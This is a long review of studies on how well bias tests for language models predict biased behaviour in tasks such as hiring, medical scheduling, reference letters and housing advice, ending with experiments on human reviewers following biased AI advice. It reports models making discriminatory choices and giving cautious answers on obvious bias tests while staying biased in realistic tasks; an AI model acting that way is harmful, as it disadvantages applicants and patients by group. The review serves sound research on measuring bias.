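The words "black" and "white" got almost the maximum score every time. But both words have meanings unrelated to race, and many of these are negative for "black" and positive for "white". Apsel and Jones raise the same problem about "dark" and "light" in the test of skin tone. Family names avoid this problem, and the bias measured with them mostly disappeared after the pilot. But a surname like Johnson is only a weak signal that someone is Black. The score on Arab and Muslim names jumped from 0.56 to exactly −1, with no variation across 50 runs, which looks more like a fault in the prompt or the scoring than a change in the model.

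### Whether the associations predict the decisions

Bai and colleagues argue that the word scores predict how a model will decide. They tested this by giving GPT-4 both tasks in one prompt, with the word list first, then the profiles, then the decision. This produced 617 pairs, each with a word score and a decision.

They analysed the pairs with a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a stereotypical decision change with the word score. The coefficient was 0.986, and e^0.986 is 2.68, so a word score one point higher multiplied the odds by 2.68. (The paper describes this as an increase in the "chance", but it is an odds ratio.) Putting the coefficient and the intercept of 0.457 into the logistic formula gives the probabilities:

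- word score of 0: 1 / (1 + e^−0.457) = 61%
- word score of 1: 1 / (1 + e^−1.443) = 81%

So the word score helps predict the decision. But GPT-4 made the stereotypical choice about 61% of the time when its word associations were perfectly balanced, so a score of zero does not guarantee fair decisions.

The correlation was 0.35 across individual prompts, or about 12% of the variance. It rose to 0.65, or 42% of the variance, when Bai and colleagues averaged the prompts for each stereotype. Averaging removes noise, as it does for counties' IAT scores. But with only 21 stereotypes, the 95% confidence interval for the higher correlation is roughly 0.30 to 0.84.

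Both correlations come from GPT-4 alone, so they show only that, within one model, topics and runs with more stereotyped associations also tend to have more stereotyped decisions. A company choosing between models needs to know whether the model with the higher association score will make worse decisions, and the evidence on that is thin and mixed. Alpaca and the smallest Llama 2 were among the least biased on both tests, but association scores rose with model size and decision scores did not.

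Bai and colleagues also ran the regression on a small open model, Llama 3 8B. The coefficient was similar, at 0.95, but with 133 usable responses the confidence interval ran from 0.09 to 1.81, so the true effect could be close to zero.

Another difficulty is that Bai and colleagues put both tasks in one prompt. They did this to give each decision its own word score, much as psychologists pair one person's IAT score with that person's behaviour. But a language model produces each answer from the preceding text, which includes its own earlier answers. If GPT-4 has written "Julia" after "wedding", it may give Julia the wedding workshop because that fits its earlier answer. Some of the correlation could therefore come from the order of the tasks, and would disappear if a user asked only for the decision.

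### Two tests made from the same words

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they tailored the decisions to the associations. Both tests use the same groups and words, so "wedding" is an item in the list in the association test and the subject of a workshop in the decision test.

Earlier researchers had found little relation between bias inside a model and bias in its behavior, and Bai and colleagues suspected that badly matched tests had hidden a relation. They therefore matched the decisions to the word test, since by the correspondence principle a relation should be easiest to find between matched tests. If the word scores had failed to predict even these decisions, there would have been little reason to use them for anything else.

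For the same reason, success doesn't show very much. Some of the decisions are unlike any that an employer or school makes. In the disability test, the model assigns workshops on "agony" and "joy" to a disabled and a non-disabled person, and in the race test it decides which of two preschoolers draws "painful" and which draws "joyful". These tasks are closer to the word test with a story added, so their results should correlate with the word test's.

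In *RPAM*, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) built a metric from the probability that a model will continue a prompt with a given word. Across 399 words, the metric correlated at 0.73 with one model's own ratings of how pleasant the words were. This shows how high the correlation can be when the metric and the ratings use the same words, but most of the 399 were ordinary words that had nothing to do with social groups.

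The model also writes the profiles of the people it assesses. In one answer, GPT-4 described Jason as confident and dominant and Sandra as submissive and obedient, then cited those traits when it recommended him as head of a project and her for a supporting role. A hiring tool receives CVs that applicants wrote, and an applicant would be unlikely to call herself submissive or obedient.

In their supplement, Bai and colleagues call the correlation primarily "a sanity check" and leave open how far word scores predict other decisions. This description is fair, but it is much weaker than their claim in the main text that the associations are diagnostic of behaviour in many decisions.

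The study's results include a case where the word test failed to predict biased decisions. In the main version of the test, the models' average association scores for Black, Hispanic and Asian names were all between −0.03 and −0.02, or almost unbiased. Yet among the decisions about race, the most biased were about hiring, where names indicated the applicants' ethnicity. This is probably because the word test paired names with pleasant and unpleasant words, while the hiring test paired them with high-status and low-status jobs. Someone using the word scores to decide which uses of GPT-4 to check would have skipped hiring.

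### Choosing between two people or judging one

A model that has to split two roles between two people can't treat them alike, so a tiny preference can look like an enormous one. Suppose the model would rate one applicant 7.1 out of 10 and the other 7.0. It will approve both if asked about each separately, but it may pick the first every time if it has to choose between them.

Bai and colleagues tested how much this matters by having GPT-4 write one profile and answer yes or no to one assignment. It answered yes slightly more often for marginalised groups than for other groups when the role was desirable (97% against 93%), and much more often when the role was undesirable (85% against 59%).

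The workshops followed this pattern. GPT-4 approved Ben for the career workshop every time and Julia 94% of the time. It approved Julia for the home workshop every time and Ben only 69% of the time. In the hiring tests with ethnic names, it answered yes at least 92% of the time for every combination of group and job, so the strong bias seen in the forced choice almost disappeared.

This doesn't prove that the forced choice exaggerates bias. A model that approves nearly everyone has little room to show a preference, and many real decisions involve a limited number of places. A manager who asks which of two finalists to promote is using the relative format, and a preference that the yes-or-no version hides can affect the outcome.

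### Decisions that other teams designed

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) ran both kinds of test on ten models, most of them newer, including GPT-5 Mini. Each prompt described two writers, one who used standard German and another who used a dialect such as Bavarian. The two tests gave similar results on education. When GPT-5 Mini saw samples of their writing, it scored 1.0 on associations and 0.91 on decisions, on a scale from −1 to 1. The decision score means that it nearly always assigned the dialect writer the job that needed less schooling.

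The association and decision tests gave conflicting results on friendliness. Most of the significant association scores linked dialect speakers with unfriendly words, but when making decisions, the models treated them as friendlier, as Germans do in surveys. This is one trait out of six, and the result came from tests that closely followed Bai and colleagues' templates.

A study of medical appointments departs further from the templates. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) first gave seven models the word test and found that most linked negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". They then had the models schedule appointments by choosing between two invented patients, one transgender and one cisgender. They presented 100 such pairs, each in both orders.

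The direction of the bias depended on the clinic. The OpenAI and Google models gave transgender patients more of the appointments for HIV tests, other sexually transmitted infections and mental health. For gynaecology and breast care, most models favoured cisgender patients. A score for general negativity can't predict both results. To predict them, a researcher would need to know which stereotype each clinic brings up, and could just as easily test the models on the scheduling task itself. The preferences shrank but didn't disappear when Hirsch and colleagues gave both patients equally urgent symptoms. A real scheduler would often know how urgent the symptoms are.

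The word test may not be measuring anything hidden. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, studied a Dutch street slang that grew out of contact with migrants' languages. GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.87 for attaching slang words to names that suggest a migration background. Some of that association is accurate, given where the slang comes from. But the models also gave stereotyped answers when asked for ratings directly. Across seven models and three sets of instructions, the word scores correlated with those ratings at 0.58. Among 83 people who took an IAT and a similar rating task, the correlation was only 0.19.

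Oldenhof and colleagues suggest calling the word test "indirect" rather than "implicit". Naming the groups openly raised the scores, and Bui and colleagues found the same for most comparisons with German dialects. They note that developers have concentrated on racism and sexism and largely overlooked dialect. If so, the gap between a model's direct answers and how it sorts words may exist only for subjects on which developers have trained it to be careful.

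### Simulated people

Researchers can also look for bias that direct questions miss by having a model play people from different groups. Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, had six models write characters with a given gender, race or political ideology, 100 for each category, and then act as them. The characters decided whether to evacuate before a flood, join a protest against official advice, share a negative article about a political opponent, or train as an astronaut or a plumber. Pairing each of the three kinds of group with each of the four decisions gave 12 cases.

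GPT-4o's characters behaved significantly differently by group in 11 of the 12 simulations. For instance, 99 of 100 Asian characters stayed away from the protest, and none of the Black or Native American characters did. When Li and colleagues instead described the decision and asked GPT-4o directly which group the person probably belonged to, its answers were significantly biased in only one case. The older GPT-3 showed the opposite pattern, with bias in all 12 direct questions and in two of the simulations.

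Much of this depends on how the model was told to create the characters. For the flood scenario, Li and colleagues told it to describe how likely the person would be to evacuate, and in what circumstances, so the stereotype could enter the description before the character decided anything. When they removed that instruction, GPT-4o's differences by gender and race in this scenario were no longer significant.

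The simulations also measure how a model predicts people will behave, which differs from how it treats them. Women do evacuate more often than men, and the simulated difference was in the same direction as the real one in all six comparisons for which Li and colleagues found enough real-world research. Exaggerated differences could mislead a government that used such simulations to plan for floods, but they are weak evidence that GPT-4o would give an Asian user worse advice.

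The direct questions also let the model answer "unknown", which the simulations did not. The older benchmark that GPT-4 passed offered a similar option, but Bai and colleagues' decision test did not. This difference alone may explain part of the gap between direct and indirect tests.

Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, removed it by keeping "unknown" as an answer throughout and changing only how the prompt indicated the group. One version mentioned an old man, and the other a person with wrinkles. When the context didn't settle the answer, the open-weight models among the 11 they tested showed over six times as much bias with the indirect cues as with the direct ones. Bias was by far the worst for caste and least for gender. This is better evidence that models treat groups differently even when the prompt doesn't name them, although answering a question about who forgets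 things is very different from deciding who gets a job.

### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which the models in Bai and colleagues' study did not do by default. Apsel and Jones repeated the word test with reasoning on and off, using the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study. The effect depended on the company:

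| Models compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1) | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Meta (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The comparisons differ between model families. Claude and Gemini have a setting that turns reasoning on, but for OpenAI the two scores come from different models, and for Llama the researchers just told the model to think step by step.

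Apsel and Jones then tried words that have nothing to do with social groups. "Cause" and "restore" are neutral in themselves, but people mostly write about causing bad things and restoring good ones, and the models made the same associations. Reasoning did not reduce these associations in any of the models, so it probably doesn't weaken associations in general. They think it may instead bring in the values that developers trained into the model, either from the start of the reasoning or as a check on a biased first answer.

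If that is right, a model might respond cautiously to a list of career words and gendered names but still favour men in a task that looks less like a test of bias. Other tests give less encouraging results. Vedula and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning did little to close the gap between direct and indirect cues. Hirsch and colleagues asked models to explain each appointment, which is not quite the same as asking them to reason first. This often made the choices for gynaecology and prostate care more balanced, but it left the bias about the same for HIV tests and increased it for mental health.

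Apsel and Jones didn't give their models any decisions to make, so we still don't know whether o3, which sorted words more evenly than GPT-4.1, would also assign jobs more evenly.

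## Bias benchmarks compared with behaviour in applications

Bai and colleagues compared their word test with decisions that used the same words. Other researchers have compared bias scores with how software behaves in practical tasks, such as flagging hate speech or writing a reference letter. They mostly found weak correlations or none, and a few correlations were opposite to the expected direction. Flaws in the bias scores probably explain some of these results, but flawed tasks or too few models may explain others.

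### Word embeddings and the software built on them

Before chatbots, developers often built language software on word embeddings that gave each word one fixed string of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, so "nurse" can end up closer to "she" than to "he". In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used this to reproduce the IAT without any people. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) starts by calculating, for each word *w*:

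s(w) = average similarity of w to male words − average similarity of w to female words

It then compares two sets of words, such as career words and family words:

WEAT = (average s of career words − average s of family words) / SD of s across both sets

If career words average 0.10, family words average −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.10, the score is 1.5. A score of 0 means both sets are equally close to the male words, relative to the female ones.

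WEAT is an *intrinsic* metric because researchers compute it from the embeddings alone. An *extrinsic* metric measures bias in a system that uses the embeddings for a task. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues counted 34 recent conference papers that used WEAT or a version of it for sentences. They knew of no research that had checked whether embeddings with lower scores led to fairer systems.

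They checked this by training hundreds of models on two tasks. The first was working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" is the farmer, and a biased system makes more mistakes on sentences like this than on ones with a male farmer. The second was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, where a biased system is more accurate for some targets of abuse than for others. To vary the bias in the embeddings, the researchers removed stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text, or moved the embeddings of particular pairs of words closer together or further apart after training.

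WEAT did not correlate consistently with bias in the tasks. The clearest correlation, a moderate positive one for pronouns, appeared with the embedding method word2vec but not with fastText. For hate speech in English, WEAT correlated positively with the gap in how much abuse the system caught when the researchers had altered the embeddings after training, and negatively when they had altered the training text. The direction of the bias also depended on the embedding method. Before any alterations, the fastText system was 10 points more precise for abuse of men than for abuse of women, while the word2vec system was 4 points less precise. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised developers to stop relying on intrinsic metrics and test their applications directly.

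Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, noticed that the two kinds of metric had mostly measured different biases. One of the WEAT word lists was about boys and maths, for example, while the pronoun task was about doctors and secretaries. They took new word lists from the data for each task, made 45 embeddings with varying amounts of bias, and calculated rank correlations, which measure how well two rankings agree:

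| Bias in the task | WEAT with its standard words | WEAT with words from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

The change for pronouns is very large, but the study's design exaggerates it. Katô and Miyao used related word lists to create the bias and to measure it. In the matched runs, they moved job words towards or away from "he" and "she", then tested the same job words with both WEAT and the pronoun task. The high correlation shows that both measures respond to the same change. It is weaker evidence that WEAT could rank embeddings that differ for ordinary reasons, such as their training text. Even when embeddings scored 0 on WEAT, accuracy still differed by about 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences,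 so a good WEAT score didn't guarantee a fair system.

Matching the words made little difference for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so detecting it requires the whole tweet, whereas WEAT uses only single words. They acknowledge that they haven't shown this.

Cao and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2022 with 19 language models, mostly versions of the early models BERT and GPT-2. They also found that it mattered whether the metrics measured the same bias. But nobody had altered the bias in those models, so the study had fewer and less varied cases to compare.

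### Questionnaires and realistic tasks

Researchers can question a modern language model directly, and many give it questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested whether the answers predict anything. They gave three questionnaires to 17 models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families:

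- The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory has 22 statements, such as "Women are too easily offended". Some are hostile to women, while others express a "benevolent" sexism in which women are pure and need men's protection.
- The Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale has eight items about Black Americans, such as whether they would be as well off as white people if they tried harder.
- The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items about five values: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity.

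These are all direct questions, so the first two measure explicit bias.

The models' answers were only moderately reliable. When the researchers reworded the items, models gave the same answer between 33% and 88% of the time, depending on the model and questionnaire. Most models' consistency was within the normal range for the 144 people who took the same tests. Replacing a colon with a question mark at the end of the prompt usually left at least 75% of answers unchanged.

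Reversing the order of the answer options had a larger effect. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on sexism, and Gemma 3 1B changed all of its answers on racism, although changing the punctuation had altered none of them. Gemma would produce this result if it always chose the option in the same position, such as the first, in which case its score would contain no information about racism.

The questionnaire scores did correlate with one another as psychologists expect in people. Models that scored higher for sexism tended to score higher for racism (0.47), those that scored higher for valuing authority tended to score higher for benevolent sexism (0.43), and those that scored higher for valuing fairness tended to score lower for hostile sexism (−0.37). With only 17 models, all three correlations fall short of the 0.48 or so needed for statistical significance in the usual two-sided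 test. Training a model to reject offensive statements would also give it low scores for both sexism and racism, so the correlation between those two may partly reflect such training.

Jung and colleagues then compared the scores with the models' results on three tasks. They dropped one model, Centaur, because it didn't follow the instructions well enough, leaving 16 models.

To measure sexism, the researchers had each model write 48 reference letters, half for a woman called Kelly and half for a man called Joseph, with the same ages and occupations. They counted words in three stereotypically male categories, such as words about ability, and two stereotypically female ones, such as "communal" words about warmth and helping others. For each category, they divided the odds of its words appearing in letters for the gender it is associated with by the odds for the other gender, then averaged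 the five ratios. A score of 1 means no difference, and the models scored between 1.42 and 1.75.

To test for racism, the researchers had each model recommend neighbourhoods in ten American cities to people who said they were white or Black, choosing five from a list of 20. They rated each neighbourhood on seven indicators, including income, poverty and unemployment, and added up the standardised ratings. Qwen 2.5 72B had the largest gap. The neighbourhoods it recommended to white users scored 3.21 points higher on average than those it recommended to Black users, or nearly half a standard deviation per indicator. Gemma 3 1B had almost no gap (0.01 points).

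For morality, the models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, such as whether to tell colleagues about an event the boss deliberately left them out of. GPT-4o judged whether each answer favoured the value in question. In a check of 100 answers, its judgements matched those of human judges 88% of the time.

None of the questionnaires predicted behaviour well. The correlations for moral values were negative or weakly positive. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to do worse on the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but wrote the most gendered letters of any model.

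### Why a model might reject sexism and still write gendered letters

Jung and colleagues offer two explanations. A statement like "Women are too easily offended" is obviously sensitive and may trigger the caution that developers trained into the model, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. The answer format also differs, because the model picks a number on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" in one case and writes a page of prose in the other. People write gendered reference letters too, so a model can learn the pattern from those letters without producing a sexist opinion.

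This explains why the correlation might be close to zero, but not why it would be negative. For racism, the most likely reason for a negative correlation is model size. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower for racism on the questionnaire but to recommend more unequal neighbourhoods. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap rose steadily from 0.86 for the smallest model to 3.21 for the largest. A small model may lack information about which neighbourhoods are rich or mostly white, and a model that picks neighbourhoods almost at random will look fair. If it also picks questionnaire answers almost at random, it will look more racist than a large model that has learned to reject the statements. Size could therefore produce a negative correlation even if stated attitudes and recommendations were unrelated among models of the same size.

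The result for sexism has a more basic problem. The published list of communal words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", letters about women will contain more communal words than otherwise identical letters about men. Suppose two 300-word letters differ only in their pronouns. Each contains six communal words that aren't pronouns, and one has "her" 12 times where the other has "his" nine times and "him" three times. The letter for the woman then has 18 communal words and the letter for the man has nine. The ratio of the odds is (18/282) / (9/291), or about 2.1. If the other four categories show no difference, the overall score is about 1.2.

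Jung and colleagues illustrate Gemini's bias with the sentence "Her warm and generous spirit makes her a beloved member of our community." Their list of communal words includes "her" as well as "warm", so some of the differences between models may reflect how often they use pronouns. The letters may well be sexist, since the studies that inspired the task found real differences in how people describe men and women, but this score is a poor way to rank models by how sexist their letters are.

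Another limitation of the moral advice is that the models behaved too similarly. All 16 favoured authority in between 23% and 34% of the relevant dilemmas, and the standard deviation between runs of a single model was as high as 5 percentage points. Such small differences would be hard to predict even with a perfect questionnaire.

Sixteen models are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If a sample of that size shows a correlation of exactly 0, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. The models come from only five families, and related models share training data and methods, so they provide less evidence than 16 independent models would. The study is still good evidence against a strong positive correlation, which a company would need before it could replace testing the task with a questionnaire. It provides little evidence about covert metrics, though,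 because it used a direct question about women, a kind of test that earlier work had already found unrevealing.

### Short prompts and longer texts

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) tested a less direct kind of benchmark. They argue that many standard bias tests are "trick tests", based on contrived situations that nobody would meet in ordinary use. For instance, few people ask a chatbot to guess whether an unnamed girl or boy is better at maths. Yet Google and Anthropic have described lower scores on a benchmark of such questions as improvements in their models.

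Their own benchmark gives the model the beginning of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compares the probability that the next word is male ("he", "his", "boy") with the probability that it is female. They checked the benchmark's results against three tasks based on common uses of chatbots. The models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a particular job, descriptions of imaginary users for product designers, and short paragraphs for people learning English. Each task covered 40 occupations, with at least 30 texts per occupation, and the researchers counted whether each text was about a man or a woman.

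They scored the results in three ways. Suppose a model makes 90% of nurses female and 90% of mechanics male. Its *neutrality* score, the average gap between the two genders' shares of an occupation, is 0.8. Its *skew*, the average of the men's share minus the women's, is 0 because the two occupations cancel out. Its *stereotype* score, the average of the stereotypical gender's share minus the other's, is 0.8.

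Seven models took both the benchmark and the tasks: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. The rank correlations were:

| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Imaginary users | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English lessons | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Someone who used the benchmark to pick the least biased Llama 2 model would have chosen the middle size on all three measures and been right in three of the nine comparisons, as often as expected from guessing. Someone choosing among all seven models would have been wrong in all nine, but random guessing would also do this about a quarter of the time, assuming the comparisons are independent. With seven models, even a correlation of 0.57 could easily arise by chance.

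Lum and colleagues also checked whether, within the Llama 2 models, the occupations with the most biased benchmark results had the most biased texts. They found little relation, even after averaging over ten wordings of the benchmark to reduce noise. Bai and colleagues' word test had done much better in this kind of comparison, but the decisions it was compared with reused the test's own words. Another difference is that the benchmark Lum and colleagues used compares the probabilities of two very unlikely continuations, since hardly any English sentence begins "accountant is his".

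The realistic tasks barely predicted one another either. The average rank correlation was 0.04 between bedtime stories and imaginary users, 0.06 between stories and English lessons, and 0.18 between imaginary users and lessons. If two realistic tasks rank models in unrelated ways, no single benchmark can predict both rankings well, however realistic it is. A model's gender bias would then vary from task to task, with no single level for a better test to find. These correlations come from at most nine models, too few to establish this, but they give developers no reason to assume that a model that writes balanced stories will also write balanced lessons.

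### Probes inside the model

Some researchers look for bias in the internal numbers of open models, which outsiders can inspect. They usually train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from these numbers whether a text is about, say, a man or a woman. They measure its success by the *AUC*, the probability that it scores a random text about one group higher than a random text about the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

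In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) ran probes for gender, race, religion and age on six models. When every sentence named a group, as in "She is a doctor", all 24 probes had an AUC of 1.000. When only 30% of sentences named one, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

Most of the fall is simple arithmetic. The researchers labelled the other 70% of sentences at random, so no probe could classify them. Take one sentence with each label. There is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that both name a group, and a 42% chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) that just one does. A good probe gets nearly all of these pairs right, because it can recognise the sentence that names a group and place it above or below the other. In the remaining 49% of pairs, neither sentence names a group and the probe can only guess. The highest possible AUC is therefore:

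0.09 + 0.42 + 0.49/2 = 0.755

The actual figures are a little lower because the probes were trained on only 300 sentences. The sentences in the 30% condition, which Hai and Li call realistic, also came from templates. When they had a language model paraphrase the sentences into more natural English, keeping the mention of a group in each, the AUC stayed between 0.98 and 1.00. So the probes lost accuracy because most sentences had nothing for them to detect, and natural wording made little difference.

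Probes have two practical problems. If every model gets a perfect score, the scores can't predict which will behave worst. The researchers estimated that age groups were almost five times as far apart inside the largest GPT-2 model as gender groups were inside Qwen 2.5 7B, yet the probe had an AUC of 1.000 in both cases. The second problem is that an auditor who tests 300 sentences has little chance of finding anything unless at least 5% or 6% of them name a group. If the probe fails below that level, the auditor can't tell whether the model is unbiased or the test is too weak.

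Hai and Li suggest that this helps explain why internal metrics correlate badly with behaviour, because researchers usually run these metrics on sentences that all name a group, while most ordinary text doesn't. That may be part of the explanation, but a perfect score on "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" is also weak evidence of bias, since any competent model of English has to represent the difference between "he" and "she".

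In another experiment, which comes closer to measuring a stereotype, Hai and Li applied a probe they had trained to separate men from women to sentences about workers of unstated gender. The probe separated mostly male jobs from mostly female ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, so the models do link jobs with gender internally. They leave open whether those links affect what a model does.

### What raises the correlation

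These results mostly fit the correspondence principle from psychology, which holds that a measure predicts behaviour better when the two closely match. A bias metric should therefore match the application in the bias measured, the format and the text. The evidence is strongest for matching the bias, as Katô and Miyao did for pronouns, even though their design exaggerated the gain from doing so.

Format probably explains why matching the words helped with pronouns but not with hate speech. To resolve a pronoun, a system has to connect "she" with "nurse" or "farmer", and WEAT measures almost exactly that connection. Jung and colleagues recommend replacing agree-or-disagree scales with behavioural tests that resemble the real task.

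Using text similar to the application's also matters, but it doesn't ensure that a bias benchmark predicts behaviour there. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained their embeddings on tweets for the hate speech task and on Wikipedia for the pronoun task, and still found no consistent correlation between bias in the embeddings and bias in the tasks. Lum and colleagues suggest basing future tests on records of real conversations with chatbots, which would also show how often users mention a group.

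Matching a metric to an application also means the metric saves less work, since Katô and Miyao needed the application's own test data to get their word lists. A matched metric could still save time for a developer checking dozens of versions of one system, if someone has first confirmed the correlation on that system.

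## Hiring reviewers who see a model's racially biased advice

A metric that closely matches a screening tool can at best predict which applicants the tool will recommend. At most companies, a person still makes the decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies let AI reject applicants without human review, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If reviewers notice and correct biased advice, a biased model may do little harm. Wilson and colleagues tested whether they do. They also gave participants an IAT, so the experiment compares a measure of the reviewers' own bias with the bias in the advice.

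### The task and the simulated advice

The experiment has usable data from 528 Americans on the survey platform Prolific. In each round, a participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four applicants were about equally qualified: two white men, and two men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth, who had the wrong experience for the job, helped disguise the study's purpose. The researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. Names, such as Gary O'Brien, and student groups, such as an Asian Student Union, signalled race. Eight of the 16 occupations were high-paid, such as nurse practitioner, and eight were low-paid, such as housekeeper.

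Three interviews can't be split evenly between two groups, so every reviewer had to favour one group. Wilson and colleagues measured how often white applicants got two of the three interviews.

Participants did the first round without advice. In the other three, they saw a green tick or a red cross from what they believed was an AI model. Neutral advice recommended one white applicant and one non-white applicant. Severely biased advice recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased advice favoured one group at a rate the researchers took from real models.

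To find that rate, they used three open models that turn a document into an embedding. They added names and student groups associated with each racial group to the same work histories, ranked the résumés by how similar their embeddings were to the job description's, and kept the top 10%. White men made up about 83% of this shortlist when compared with Black men, 73% with Asian men and 69% with Hispanic men. The simulated AI favoured white applicants at these rates in some rounds and non-white applicants at the same rates in others.

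A shortlist can turn a modest difference in scores into a large difference in outcomes. If both groups' similarity scores followed bell curves with the same spread, and white applicants averaged half a standard deviation higher, white applicants would take about 71% of the places in the top tenth. The three models share a parent model, so they are weaker evidence about hiring software in general than three unrelated systems would be.

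### How closely people followed it

Without advice, reviewers showed no significant preference for either group. With biased advice, they mostly did what it recommended. These are the estimates from the study's statistical model, averaged over the three racial comparisons:

| Advice | How often the AI favoured white applicants | How often reviewers did, high-paid jobs | How often reviewers did, low-paid jobs |
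|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate, for white applicants | about 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate, for non-white applicants | about 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Severe, for white applicants | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Severe, for non-white applicants | 0% | 9% | 14% |

Reviewers resisted the AI's advice a little when the bias was severe, but when it was moderate, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. Wilson and colleagues compared each kind of biased advice with no advice and with neutral advice. Thirteen of these 16 comparisons were significant, and the three exceptions all involved moderate bias.

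The percentages in the table overstate the effect on an individual applicant, because a white "majority" means two places out of three. With moderate advice favoring white applicants in high-paid jobs, each white applicant would get an interview 87.5% of the time and each non-white applicant 62.5%. The gap is still large, with the non-white applicants' rate at 71% of the white applicants' rate, below the 80% threshold in American employment law.

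This is strong evidence for the user effect link, because the researchers assigned the advice at random. But the qualified applicants were about equally good and the AI never recommended the unqualified one, so reviewers could follow its advice without choosing a worse applicant. The experiment therefore shows that people follow biased advice when choosing between similar applicants, but not whether they would follow it if it recommended someone clearly worse.

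Participants chose the unqualified applicant in 345 of the original 2,300 rounds (15%), probably because some were rushing. Wilson and colleagues removed those rounds and another 429 because of an error in how often the AI had recommended each group, leaving 1,526 to analyse.

### The reviewers' own bias, and their doubts

The IAT in this study paired racial groups with words about status, such as "capable" and "incapable". That should suit a hiring task better than the usual test of pleasant and unpleasant words. On average, participants associated white people with high status more than they did Black, Asian or Hispanic people. But when the researchers searched for the factors that best explained reviewers' choices, neither IAT scores nor answers to direct questions about race and status were among them.

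Participants may have differed too little for the IAT to predict much. Once the statistical model accounted for the advice and the job, differences between participants explained only about 5% of the remaining variation, so even a good test of personal bias could not have correlated strongly with their choices. The analysis was also exploratory, and in another version IAT scores slightly improved the predictions.

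In half of the conditions, people took the IAT before the hiring task. The university's press release, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), reports that bias dropped 13% when people took the IAT first, and suggests that companies could use such tests in training. The paper supports a weaker claim. People who took the IAT first favoured white applicants less for high-paid jobs relative to low-paid ones, and this overall pattern was statistically significant. The 13% figure describes particular comparisons within the pattern, none of which was significant.

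There is also no good evidence that taking the test made anyone more resistant to the AI. The pattern covers all the rounds, including those without advice, and it did not vary detectably with the kind of advice. Sorting faces of different races just before choosing between applicants of different races may also have shown participants what the study was about.

Doubting the advice gave people only partial protection. Participants who said the advice had not been important to them changed their choices by an average of 4 percentage points when severe bias matched the stereotype, with white men recommended for high-paid jobs and non-white men for low-paid ones. When severe bias went against the stereotype, they changed their choices by 49 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar prejudice more easily than an unfamiliar one. But the exact figures are unreliable,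 because only 15% of participants called the advice unimportant and they were spread over several conditions. Participants also gave these opinions after making their choices, and may not have known what had influenced them.

### Professionals and real platforms

Most of the remaining limits concern realism. The participants were not working as recruiters, the AI was simulated, and nobody was actually hired. The senior researcher, Aylin Caliskan, says in the press release that privacy concerns make real hiring data almost impossible to get.

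An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre provides some of the missing evidence. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or played a game that tested whether they would repay a loan. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well.

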